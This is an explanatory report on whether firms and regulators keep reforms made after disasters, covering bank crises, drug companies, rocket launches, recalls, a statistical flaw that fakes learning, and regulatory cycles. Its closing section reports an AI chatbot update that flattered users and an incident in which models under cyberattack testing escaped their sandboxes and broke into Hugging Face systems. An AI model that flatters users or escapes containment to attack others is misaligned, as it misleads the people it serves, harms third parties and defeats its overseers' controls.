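Inspectors can establish which controls a firm has, but they can rarely tell whether a past disaster is the reason. Economists and management researchers have tried to find out by comparing many firms. If a disaster permanently changes a firm's practice, that firm should do better in the next one than similar firms that escaped the first. Banks allow this comparison because the Russian default and the collapse of LTCM in 1998 hurt some much more than others, and a larger crisis hit them all in 2007.

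### Banks in 1998 and 2007

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, tested two rival hypotheses. According to the learning hypothesis, a bank that suffers badly in one crisis changes its business model or takes less risk, and so does better than other banks in the next. According to the business model hypothesis, the bank suffered because of how it makes money, and it suffers again because it doesn't change, perhaps because changing would cost it profits. If every crisis is unique and neither hypothesis is right, a bank's losses in the two crises should be unrelated.

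The economists took 347 US financial firms, nearly all of them banks, that had shares on the market in July 1998 and still existed at the end of 2006. They measured each bank's return in 1998 from 3 August to the day its share price was lowest that year. The average was a loss of 26%. For the later crisis they used the yearly rate of return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged −31%. The straight line that best fits the two sets of returns is:

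return per year in 2007–08 = −13.65% + 0.655 × return in 1998

For a bank whose shares lost 40% in 1998, the line predicts a return of −13.65 − 0.655 × 40 = −39.9% a year, so $100 of its shares would be worth about $47 after the 18 months. A bank with the average loss of 26% would return −30.7% a year, which leaves about $58. Each extra percentage point lost in 1998 went with a further loss of 0.66 points a year in the later crisis, the opposite of what the learning hypothesis predicts.

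This pattern is of little use for predicting how any single bank will do, because the 1998 returns account for only 6% of the variation in the later ones. If the rest is random and follows a bell curve, the bank that lost 40% would do worse than the bank that lost 26% only about 58% of the time.

Most of the pattern comes from the banks that did worst in 1998. The fifth of banks with the largest losses that year did about 23 points a year worse in the later crisis than the fifth with the smallest losses, while the three groups in between did not differ reliably from the best. The pattern held only among the larger half of the sample, banks with more than about $2 billion of assets. Within the sample, Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no difference in the effect between banks above $50 billion and the rest. This counts against one possible explanation, that large banks had less need to change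 because they expected the government to rescue them, since the effect should then have been strongest among the largest banks.

Of the 347 banks, 26 (7.5%) failed between July 2007 and the end of 2009. Regulators closed 15 of them, and the others sold themselves for less than their market price, lost their stock exchange listing or filed for bankruptcy. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) lower was 5 percentage points more likely to fail, even after the economists adjusted for its size, leverage and 2006 return. That raises the probability of failure from a base of 7.5% to about 12.5%.

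A reckless chief executive who stayed in the job could produce the same pattern even if the bank itself had no lasting weakness. The same person was in charge in 1998 and 2006 at 43% of the banks. But the link between the two crises was clear at the banks that had changed their chief executive, where each point lost in 1998 was associated with a loss of about 0.59 points a year in the later crisis. The estimate was 0.37 at banks that had kept theirs. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it is estimated too imprecisely to tell whether keeping the same person helped or hurt.

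Fahlenbrach and colleagues also checked whether they had simply found banks whose shares always do badly. Returns over 50 trading days in the calm autumn of 1997 did not predict returns in 2007–08, and returns in the 1998 crisis did not predict returns from July 2005 to December 2006. The link appears only between one crisis and another. The link shrank by about a third when the economists measured the later crisis to the end of 2009, and it was not statistically significant at the usual level for the full sample when they used a method that gives less weight to extreme cases.

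Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises, whereas about 39 would have been if results in the two had been unrelated. Before each crisis, these 51 had grown faster, borrowed more and relied more on short-term loans than other banks. In 2006, 18% of their debt was due within a year, compared with 8.5% at the other banks. Their assets had grown by 17% a year over the previous three years, compared with 10% at the others.

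These are features of a whole business, and banks' reforms after 1998 mostly concerned one part of it. Lenders investigated hedge funds more thoroughly after LTCM, and they had no material losses on hedge funds in the first year of the next crisis. The heaviest losses came from mortgage securities, at banks that were still growing fast on short-term borrowing. Lehman Brothers' chief executive, who had also led the firm in 1998, said "We learned a ton in '98" in March 2008, six months before Lehman failed.

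The study measures share prices, which are only indirect evidence of practice. Fahlenbrach and colleagues concede that the banks hurt in 1998 may have learned to buy safer assets, but that assets that looked safe, such as highly rated mortgage securities, turned out to be the worst. They respond that those banks still had riskier funding, which anyone could have seen in advance. Because the study only compares banks with one another, it would also miss any lesson that all of them learned equally well. The result also doesn't show that the banks were foolish, since fast growth on borrowed money may have earned shareholders more in the good years than it cost them in the bad ones.

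### How long banks remember

Bouwman and Malmendier (2015), in *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, found a more hopeful result in US banks' regulatory reports from 1984 to 2010. Banks that had survived a period with too little capital later held more of it. They also took less risk 10 to 25 years afterwards, as measured by bad loans, loans written off and swings in earnings. However, banks that had seen many other banks fail held less capital and took more risk.

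The two findings are compatible, because a fall in the share price and a shortage of capital affect a bank differently. Bank shares recovered 18% on average in the six months after their low point in 1998, so a manager might reasonably have concluded that the bank only needed to wait. A bank that is short of capital has to deal with its supervisors, who can order it to rebuild its capital, and it may have to cut lending or sell new shares. Some of the change may therefore have begun as compliance with supervisors' orders.

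Surviving banks can also be more cautious as a group without having learned anything, because reckless banks are more likely to fail. Suppose 100 banks run short of capital, half of them cautious by habit and half reckless. If 10 of the cautious banks and 30 of the reckless ones fail, two-thirds of the survivors are cautious, although no bank has changed. Bouwman and Malmendier call their evidence "suggestive" of institutional memory, which seems about right.

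The bad effect of watching others fail casts doubt on the idea that an industry learns from one firm's disaster. A bank that sees its rivals collapse may conclude that it has better judgement than they had, or it may gain customers and face less competition. In either case, their failures have not made it more careful. This fits with how little Knight's router failure had changed the controls at Goldman Sachs a year later.

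Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, proposed that banks get worse at spotting bad loans the longer it has been since their last "bust". Experienced loan officers leave or are promoted, their replacements have never seen many loans go wrong at once, and those who stay get out of practice. If 10% of a bank's officers leave every year, only about 35% of those who lived through a bust are still there after ten years, and 12% after twenty.

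The bank's own checks weaken at the same time. Reviewers judge a loan officer largely by how many of the officer's loans go bad, and in good years hardly any do, so careful and careless officers look the same. Investors and supervisors have the same difficulty judging the bank. Model validators probably face a similar problem, since a bad model can look as accurate as a good one until conditions change.

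To test the idea, Berger and Udell defined a bank's last bust as the year, out of the previous ten, when it had set aside the largest share of its loans against losses. They asked whether lending rose, interest margins narrowed and managers reported looser standards as the bust receded into the past. Their data, from 1980 to 2000, included more than 200,000 observations of banks' loan growth, 2 million of interest rates on individual loans and 2,000 survey answers from senior managers. The results supported the hypothesis. Some of their tests compared banks only with other banks in the same year, so an economic boom that raised every bank's lending cannot explain the result.

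Some of the growth in lending after a bust may be a return to normal. When a bank's lending shrinks, the share set aside rises even if the sum stays the same, so a year of low lending is more likely to count as a bust. The tests on interest rates and survey answers do not have this weakness. Looser standards are also not always worse. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained that banks at the bottom of the cycle refused good borrowers along with bad ones. Some of the caution that fades after a disaster may be an overreaction, as it may have been with hedge-fund margins after 1999.

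If people remember the lessons of a disaster, they should take them to their next jobs. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* tracked the careers of 658 chief executives of US commercial banks from 1992 to 2022. Those who had earlier worked in a more junior role at a bank that got into distress ran banks with more capital and more cash-like assets. Recent bad experiences had more influence than old ones, and good experiences had none. Some of the difference could come from the boards that hired these executives, which may already have wanted someone cautious.

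A bank can also try to rely less on individuals' memories by setting up a strong risk department. According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that among 74 US bank holding companies, those with strong and independent risk management tended to have lower risk overall. This is the most direct statistical support for a reform that banks commonly promise after a disaster. But a board that dislikes risk will probably both hire a strong risk department and avoid dangerous businesses, so it is hard to tell from this comparison how much the department itself reduces risk. Credit Suisse's credit risk department agreed to raise the limits on Archegos even though it was independent.

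### Drug companies after a serious error

Bank crises are rare, so researchers studying how firms respond to their own mistakes often turn to industries where mistakes are more frequent. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied the companies that introduced approved drugs in the US between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error. An error counted as serious if the company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the US drug regulator refused to approve a new one, or a drug's label gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind.

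After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more, and published more scientific articles linked to new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues read this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The shift then weakened, companies returned to other goals, and more errors followed. Polidoro said that no company in the sample excelled at safety and its other goals at the same time.

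The data cover eight years, so any drift back they show takes years rather than decades. The cycle can also be longer. The researchers based their theory on NASA's Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents, which happened 17 years apart, in 1986 and 2003.

Firms may return to normal because they have finished the necessary work rather than forgotten the disaster. A company that has had to withdraw a drug may owe the regulator new trials, and its testing falls when they end. Similarly, a bank may hire 50 people to repair its models and let 30 of them go when the repairs are done. But the finding that new errors followed makes forgetting more plausible.

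Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned this account into a computer simulation. A simulated firm's knowledge grows while its attention to safety is high and decays when attention falls, and errors become more likely as knowledge decays. The simulated firms that care most about safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. The simulation uses no new data, so it can show that the account is internally consistent but not that real firms behave this way.

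Cycles can also arise without firms forgetting anything. *Subverting Process-Based Controls* attributes the ups and downs in car recalls partly to opportunism among carmakers and their suppliers. In its simulation, each firm chooses whether to cooperate or cheat based on how much it trusts the others. Cheating spreads through the network and then recedes, producing cycles like those in recalls.

### Rockets, car recalls and pipelines

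Rocket launches suit this kind of research because there are many of them and nobody can hide a failure. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, covered more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. A year later, they had kept 89% of what they learned from a failure but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

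If the yearly rate of loss is constant, an organisation loses half of what it learns from a failure in about six years and keeps about 31% after ten. It loses half of what it learns from a success in about eight months.

Madsen and Desai illustrated the difference with the shuttle programme. In 2002 foam insulation broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. When the same thing destroyed Columbia a few months later, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. Knight Capital's 2011 loss was a similar warning. In a University of Colorado Denver release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advised organisations to study small failures and near misses because doing so costs less than waiting for a large failure.

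It may also matter whether the firm or a regulator starts the repair. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, examined every recall by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the US from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls did more than government-ordered ones to reduce the number of ordered recalls later. Haunschild and Rhee attributed this partly to shallower learning after an order, when a company may do only what the regulator demands. The effect differed between carmakers with wide and narrow ranges of cars.

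Part of this result has a simpler explanation. If a carmaker voluntarily recalls a model with bad brakes, the government doesn't have to order that recall, so ordered recalls fall even if the company's engineering doesn't change. Companies that recall cars voluntarily are probably also more careful. The finding is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that a reform works better when the firm chooses it. The European Central Bank's binding decisions on bank models suggest the opposite, since a bank had to fix its model before the restriction was lifted.

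Fixing one problem can also draw attention away from others. *Driven to Distraction*, published in 2022, used accident reports that US natural gas pipeline operators filed with their regulator from 2002 to 2012. After an accident caused by human error, an operator had fewer accidents of that kind and more from other causes. After an accident with another cause, it improved less. The researchers think that human error takes up so much of an operator's attention that less is left for corroded pipes and faulty equipment.

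Total accidents can rise even when a fix works. Suppose an operator has 10 accidents a decade from human error and 90 from other causes. If a campaign against human error cuts the 10 to 7 but the 90 rise by 5%, the total goes from 100 to 101.5. The equivalent at a bank would be retraining the trader who typed the wrong number while the monitoring software keeps filtering out alerts.

Firms seem quick to assign blame for failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. She concluded that many failures go unreported and that their lessons are lost.

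### How a method can find learning that never happened

Edmondson's interviews and the launch statistics contradict each other. Researchers who spend time inside organisations find that learning from failure is rare, while those who analyse large sets of records usually find that organisations do learn from it. Bennett and Snyder traced part of the disagreement to a common statistical method, which uses running totals of an organisation's past successes and failures to predict whether an attempt will fail. If a higher total of failures lowers the predicted risk, the researcher concludes that the organisation learned from failing.

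An example shows what goes wrong. A company launches ten rockets, each with a one in five chance of failing regardless of earlier launches. The fifth and tenth happen to fail.

| Launch | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Success |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | Failure |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
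| 8 | 6 | 1 | Success |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | Success |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | Failure |

The company failed once in its first five launches and once in its last five, so it did not improve. But the formula that best fits the table is:

chance of failure = −0.2 + 0.2 × earlier successes − 0.8 × earlier failures

Read literally, each earlier failure cuts the chance of another by 80 percentage points, and each success raises it by 20.

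This happens because the total of failures stays constant between two failures while the total of successes climbs, and each stretch ends in a failure by definition. Successes therefore seem to lead to failure. The formula then has to subtract a large amount each time the total of failures rises, to bring the predicted risk back down for the next stretch, and that subtraction looks like learning. The same thing happens no matter when the failures occur, as long as each stretch runs from one failure to the next.

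Bennett and Snyder ran the test on a larger scale, simulating 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure and no learning. In one set, each past failure appeared to cut the risk of another by about 3 percentage points, three times the actual risk, and the result was statistically significant. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and found "significant" learning in most of the sets, and longer records did not fix the problem.

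A second fault makes false results look more certain than they are. Standard significance tests assume that the effects of past chance events fade, but a running total retains them permanently. Its random variation grows as the record lengthens, so the usual significance threshold no longer limits false positives to the rate researchers expect. Statisticians call this the unit root problem.

The pair then applied the common method to records of US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, first replacing the real deaths with random ones. The true risk of death within a day of surgery was 1.18%, but each earlier death appeared to cut the next patient's risk by about 0.35 percentage points. With the real deaths, the apparent benefit was about half that size, yet a researcher who saw only that result would have reported strong learning.

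The alternative method looks only at the most recent operations. A transplant that followed a death was, if anything, slightly more likely to end in another death, at roughly 1.9% against 1.18%, although the true rate after a death could have been anywhere from 1% to 2.5%. Deaths further back, up to ten transplants earlier, made no clear difference. The method can detect learning, since it found the drop in risk in simulated data where failures made the next five attempts safer.

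This test detects only quick learning, however. Transplants at a given centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them span about three months. A hospital that took a year to change its procedures after a death, then kept the new ones for twenty years, would show little or no learning in this test. Bennett and Snyder give good reasons to distrust the older evidence that firms learn, but their liver transplant results provide little evidence about whether slow reforms last.

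### Which results the objection touches

The launch study is the most exposed to this criticism. Bennett and Snyder list it among the studies that use the common method, along with research on railways, airlines and heart surgeons. Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned a lot from failures and little from successes, which is the pattern the method produces from random data. The figures of 89% and 34% come from the same kind of model, so the six-year half-life is a doubtful estimate of how long a lesson lasts. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun each study, and they note that extra controls may have reduced the problem in some of them.

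Studies of airlines have another problem, because an airline with a very bad safety record is unlikely to grow old. Desai pointed to research in which older airlines, which have had more past failures, have fewer accidents. The older airlines would look safer even if none of them had learned anything.

The car recall study follows the same tradition, but here the flaw would probably work against its main result. Haunschild and Rhee found that firms learned more from voluntary recalls than from ordered ones. Predicting ordered recalls from running totals of both kinds tends to exaggerate learning from past ordered recalls, for the same reason that it exaggerates learning from rocket failures. The likelier problem with their result is that a voluntary recall removes the need for an order, so ordered recalls could fall even if firms learned nothing.

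The objection is harder to settle for pipelines. Using running totals of two kinds of accident could make past accidents of each kind seem to reduce later ones of the same kind and increase those of the other, which is the pattern the researchers found for human error. But the same flaw should produce a similar pattern for accidents with other causes, and the researchers found weaker learning for those. The method alone does not easily explain that difference.

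The main drug company result is fairly safe because it concerns patents and trials, and a run of good years that ends in an error cannot by itself make a company file fewer patents afterwards. The bank studies do not use running totals of success and failure either. Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared two crises and ran their own checks against calm years, while Berger and Udell counted the years since a bank's worst losses. However, the share prices and lending figures in these studies are limited evidence of changes in practice.

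In 2026 the journal Strategy Science gave Bennett and Snyder its best paper award. The award committee said that the flaw could also affect research on how firms learn from mergers and alliances, where running totals are just as common. It added that, unless they correct for the flaw, researchers learn more from studying a few organisations closely than from large samples. That is a reason to prefer reports like those on Credit Suisse and Citigroup, whose investigators could see which warnings staff ignored. However, such reports exist only for firms where something went wrong.

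## Explanations: who drove the changes and why some lasted

Statistical studies rarely show who ordered a reform or why a firm later dropped it. Case reports and dated rules sometimes do, and the table classifies eighteen such reforms. The durations run to December 2026.

| Change | Driver | Scope | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's fixes to a quoting system, 2011 | Firm | Narrow | Unknown; Knight merged in 2013 |
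| Citigroup's block on large baskets in New York, 2013 | Firm | Broad, on one desk | At least 9 years |
| Credit Suisse's dynamic margin on swaps, 2021 | Firm | Broad | Months, until the bank began leaving the business |
| Zillow's exit from house buying, 2021 | Firm | Broad | Still in place in August 2022 |
| NYSE curbs on program trading, 1990 | Industry | Narrow | 17 years |
| New recovery assumption in the copula, about 2008 | Industry | Narrow | At least until 2014 |
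| Option prices that allow for crashes, 1987 | Trading partners | Narrow | 39 years so far |
| Discounting swaps at the overnight rate, by 2010 | Trading partners | Narrow | 16 years so far |
| Ban on stub quotes, 2010 | Regulator | Narrow | 16 years so far |
| Market access rule, 2011 | Regulator | Broad | 15 years so far, though examiners still find weak limits |
| US guidance on models, 2011 | Regulator | Broad | 15 years, then a looser text |
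| Bank stress tests, 2012 | Regulator | Broad | Narrowed after less than 6 years |
| Market-wide trading halts, 1988 | Unclear: exchanges and regulators | Broad | 38 years so far |
| Higher margins for hedge funds, 1999 | Unclear: banks and supervisors | Broad | Less than 8 years |
| Closer checks on hedge-fund clients, 1999 | Unclear: banks and supervisors | Broad | At least 8 years |
| Stricter ratings of commercial mortgage securities, after 2008 | Unclear: agencies and lawmakers | Broad | Weaker at S&P after 2011 |
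| Exchange kill switches, 2012 | Unclear: exchanges and the SEC | Broad | Two of four exchange groups had them by December 2012 |
| JPMorgan's tighter model review, 2012 | Unclear: bank and regulators | Broad | About 2 years on record, mostly the bank's own |

Both changes that trading partners drove are still in use. Changes that a single firm made are hard to track, because firms merge or leave the business, as Knight and Credit Suisse did. Narrow fixes have lasted at least as well as broad changes, probably because they restrict people less and so give them less reason to object. They also protect against fewer problems. After 1987, for example, dealers stopped using one volatility for every index option, but they later built a CDO business on a model that assumed one correlation for the whole pool.

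In six cases it is unclear who drove the change, usually because a firm acted while regulators were investigating it or while a new rule seemed likely. Exchanges built kill switches in 2012, perhaps to head off legislation. If fear of a rule was the cause, regulators drove the change without writing one. Regulators respond to threats too. Romano points out in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that much of what agencies did to ease Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law on company accounts, came after Congress had acted or threatened to act.

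Timing is the best evidence in such cases. A change that a firm made before anyone was talking about a rule was probably its own idea, while one that firms drop as soon as the threat of a rule passes was probably a response to that threat. A survey of futures traders' order limits before and after the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 would therefore help show why firms had those limits.

### Four explanations

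**Some changes last because reversing them loses money immediately.** An option dealer who returned to a single volatility would sell crash insurance too cheaply and start losing money the same day, so the change holds without anyone remembering 1987 or enforcing a rule. Citigroup's New York block does not fit this explanation. The bank could have removed it at no cost on an ordinary day, yet it stayed for at least nine years. Keeping it also cost almost nothing. A change seems to be in danger when keeping it costs more than dropping it. If both are cheap, it may survive because nobody bothers to remove it.

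*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) applies similar reasoning to rules. Once large banks have paid to comply, they have less reason to lobby for repeal, because the rule weighs more heavily on small rivals. If compliance costs a bank with $50 billion of revenue $500 million a year (1%) and a bank with $100 million of revenue $5 million (5%), repeal would save the small bank a larger share of its revenue. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that regulation sometimes acted as "a bit of a moat around our business". The OCC still replaced the 2011 guidance on models, and it listed industry feedback among its reasons.

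**No single firm can undo the change.** When a reform is built into a shared system, individual firms cannot quietly opt out, but the system's owner can still end the reform for everyone. After LCH.Clearnet switched to the overnight rate, a dealer that preferred Libor still had to pay on the clearing house's figures. Market-wide trading halts work in a similar way, and they survived because the exchanges chose to keep updating them. Trading firms could not switch off the curbs on program trading either, but the exchange did so after 17 years.

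Swap discounting fits both explanations, so it can't show which matters more. Dealers moved to the overnight rate before the clearing house did, which suggests that the cost of mispricing would have been enough on its own.

Some changes may fade because competitors profit by relaxing them. Hedge-fund margins after 1999 and S&P's ratings after 2011 fit this explanation. London's prime brokers do not, because they also competed for hedge funds but kept leverage roughly steady. Competition may undo a change only where one firm is willing to relax it first and others feel they must follow.

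Managers compete for pay as well as for clients, so a control can lapse even if no client asks for it to be loosened. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, gives the example of a bank that realises its mortgage securities are toxic. If the people selling them expect bonuses of $10 million to $20 million when this year's deals close, they will resist any order to stop, and some may leave for another bank.

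**The people who remember the loss leave.** This explanation for why changes fade partly fits Credit Suisse, which replaced senior risk staff with less experienced people before Archegos, although the analyst who covered the fund still remembered the previous year's loss. It does not fit option pricing, which has not returned to its pattern before the 1987 crash even though few traders who lived through the crash can still be trading. Memory seems to matter most for controls that depend on somebody's judgement or willingness to argue.

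Competition best explains the private reforms that faded. It explains less about the stress tests and the guidance on models, because Congress and regulators do not lose clients to rivals. They can still worry that their banks will lose business to foreign banks, which is partly why the EU postponed its market-risk standard. All four explanations come from the cases in the table, so their fit with those cases is only weak confirmation.

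### Coffee's cycle

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks that reforms wear away because the firms they restrict have more reason to keep lobbying than the public does. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose that each year a rule costs 20 banks $100 million each and benefits 300 million people by $10 each. The public gains $3 billion and the banks lose $2 billion, so the rule is worth keeping. But each bank could sensibly spend millions fighting it, while no member of the public would spend more than $10 defending it.

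Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a crisis briefly reverses this advantage. Politicians see a chance to gain support and organise the public. Congress passes a law, public attention moves on, and the industry regains its influence. Regulators then write weak rules and enforce them timidly, and eventually Congress cuts back the law. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He thinks rules against systemic risk, the risk that one bank's failure brings down others, are especially vulnerable to this cycle. Even groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks, because such rules can reduce lending and employment.

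His strongest example is bankers' pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told regulators to discourage bonuses that could lead a bank to large losses. One draft rule would have made senior executives at the largest banks wait four years for 60% of their bonuses, so the bank could cancel the money if the deals went bad. Banks resisted proposals to cover traders, who could move to hedge funds where no such rules applied. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and a revised version in 2016 but adopted neither, and the effort had ended by 2018. Most of this happened under the president who signed the law, so a change of government can't be the whole explanation.

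Coffee also cites the 2018 law that raised the threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Countrywide, the largest US subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, had been in that range, as was Silicon Valley Bank when it failed five years after he wrote. That looks like a good prediction, although deregulation was not a cause of the failure according to the early conclusions of the Federal Reserve's latest review.

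He concedes that crisis laws can go too far. He thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, and that Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement for auditors to check a company's internal controls was too expensive for small companies. In his view, regulators rarely find the "Goldilocks point" where rules are neither too strict nor too loose.

Coffee expected the cycle to be slower in Europe, because no single party can take control of the EU and undo its laws. He also acknowledged that Europe's cycle might just be unfinished. The EU's postponement of the market-risk standard gives some support to that possibility.

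### Romano's reply

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks that laws written during a crisis tend to be poor from the start. Legislators have to be seen to "do something" before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals already prepared for another purpose. Her best example is Sarbanes-Oxley's internal-control audit, which Congress copied from a 1991 banking law and applied to public companies of every size without analysing the cost. In *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she also reports that studies of company performance found no benefit from independent audit committees, another of the law's requirements.

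She also thinks that such laws are too hard to remove. Repeal requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, or a large enough majority to override a veto. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the internal-control audit. Coffee describes the easing of this requirement as quick, because the auditors' regulator had relaxed its standard several years earlier. In June 2025 a House subcommittee was still debating the requirement's cost, in a hearing called *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*.

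In her 2024 paper, Romano tested part of her theory on 25 important US banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten came during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end. The odds that Congress would pass an important banking law in a given year were about 3.9 times as high in these crisis periods as in other years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 11. Judging by their wording, the crisis laws were also more restrictive and complex. They were followed by more regulation too, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others.

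The economist Francesco Trebbi (2024), in *Discussion of Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, did not find this conclusive. Three crises are very few, whereas he counts twelve between 1915 and 2016 if currency and inflation crises are included. He also doubts that the wording of regulations measures their strictness. For US oil and gas companies, a measure based on the text of regulations did not distinguish deregulation in 2005 from regulation. The 2018 banking law shows how this can happen. It raised a threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, which freed many banks from a rule but barely changed the number of words.

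Trebbi's more important objection is that regulators can learn from a crisis. If it reveals a danger that nobody had noticed, stricter and more complicated rules may be the right response. To prove that a rule was a mistake, Romano would have to compare it with the rule Congress should have written, which is very hard to do.

The fifteen rules that followed model-risk disasters partly support both Romano and Coffee. Regulators, lawmakers or exchanges have repealed or weakened only four of the twelve that took effect, which seems to fit the stickiness Romano describes. The other three never took effect in the countries concerned, as Coffee would expect, and neither did the rules on bankers' pay. Industry lobbying may be most effective before a rule starts, while firms can still avoid the cost of complying.

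McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, thinks that governments regulate too much after a crisis and too little in a boom, when borrowing builds up and restraint would be most useful. In his reading of US history, the average level of regulation has been about right but the timing has been wrong. He discusses automatic triggers for some rules as one way to reduce the problem, since officials would not need the political will to tighten them during a boom.

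### Review dates

Romano wants crisis laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. Each law would include the criteria for judging it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses paid more to borrow. A panel of independent experts would recommend renewal, revision or repeal, and its proposal would go to a vote even if the congressional committees ignored it.

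Romano points to the US states, 35 of which passed laws in the 1970s requiring periodic reviews of their agencies. The reviews closed some minor agencies and improved others. Congress also gave the CFTC an expiry date when it created the agency in 1974, and has kept renewing the agency since. Romano acknowledges that studies of the state reviews are few and mostly qualitative. Reviewing a state agency is also less contested than reviewing the rules for the largest banks.

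An expiry date changes what happens if Congress does nothing. Suppose Congress has a one in five chance of agreeing on any bill about a rule in a given year. Without an expiry date, the rule has at least an 80% chance of surviving the year unchanged. If it expires that year, it has at most a 20% chance of surviving. The automatic vote would make inaction less likely but would not guarantee agreement.

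Coffee objects that the industry would dominate the review, and that agencies fix bad rules soon enough without one. Romano calls this inconsistent, because agencies that give in to industry can't also be trusted to correct the law. But agencies could do both, because banks that fight every rule that costs them money will help to remove useless rules along with useful ones. Romano also argues that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby against the industry in normal times, and that businesses often disagree with each other. That weakens Coffee's view that the industry is unopposed, though those groups have less reason to fight over bank capital than over shareholder rights.

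In his 2018 article, Coffee proposed a permanent watchdog instead. Its first members would choose their own successors, so a new government could not easily replace them. It would comment publicly on any plan to change the rules and might be able to delay a change for up to a year. A government could adopt both proposals, since Romano's panel would review whether a rule had worked and Coffee's watchdog would make it harder to weaken a rule quietly.

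### Telling forgetting from correction

A reform's age alone can't show whether it was weakened because people forgot the disaster or because they learned the reform was badly designed, since both happen over time. The reasons given at the time are more useful, if someone checks whether they were true and still applied. The NYSE said it dropped its program-trading curbs because they had lost much of their meaning. That is plausible, since the exchange had wanted the curbs and kept the market-wide halts, so the change looks like a correction rather than forgetting. Citigroup may have been right to loosen its price-move threshold in the pandemic, but its failure to review the threshold afterwards was forgetting.

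A correction to a reform should remove what proved costly or useless and keep what addressed the original fault. The 2026 guidance on models does this in part. Dropping yearly reviews of trivial models may be a correction, but the agencies also dropped the warnings that best fitted JPMorgan's failure. The OCC's announcement gave no figures for what yearly reviews had cost or how many serious faults they had caught. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on managing model risk, but the case for correction would be stronger if they had asked before withdrawing the old guidance.

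Supervisors' own records could supply much of the missing evidence. But the OCC and FDIC's August 2026 rule on examinations also limited supervisory lookbacks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). If examiners review less past conduct, it will be harder to tell later whether the narrower approach missed anything.

The most direct test is what happens after a rule is loosened, but the results come slowly. Coffee estimated that the 2018 law released about two dozen banks from the stricter regime. If 1% of such banks fail in an average year, about one would fail within five years even without the loosening, so Silicon Valley Bank's collapse alone can't show that the loosening did harm. Comparing interest-rate risk, capital and breaches of limits at the released banks and at slightly larger ones, before and after 2018, would give an answer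 sooner, because these change much more often than banks fail.

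## AI laboratories after their own incidents

Most of the important reforms at AI laboratories date from the second half of 2026, so none has had time to prove durable. But we can already ask how much each one covers, who pressed for it and which outsiders can check it.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May the company said that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its pre-launch tests measured flattery.

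OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try updates early and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It published GPT-5's flattery scores when it released the model in August 2025, so it kept the narrowest of these promises at least until then. The promise to block launches is broader and much harder to check, because outsiders don't usually hear about cancelled launches.

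Customers drove this change and could judge the result by talking to the chatbot. The serious failures of 2026 mostly began in training and testing, where customers could not see them.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

AI companies now train models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using other software. During training and testing, the company usually confines a model to a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

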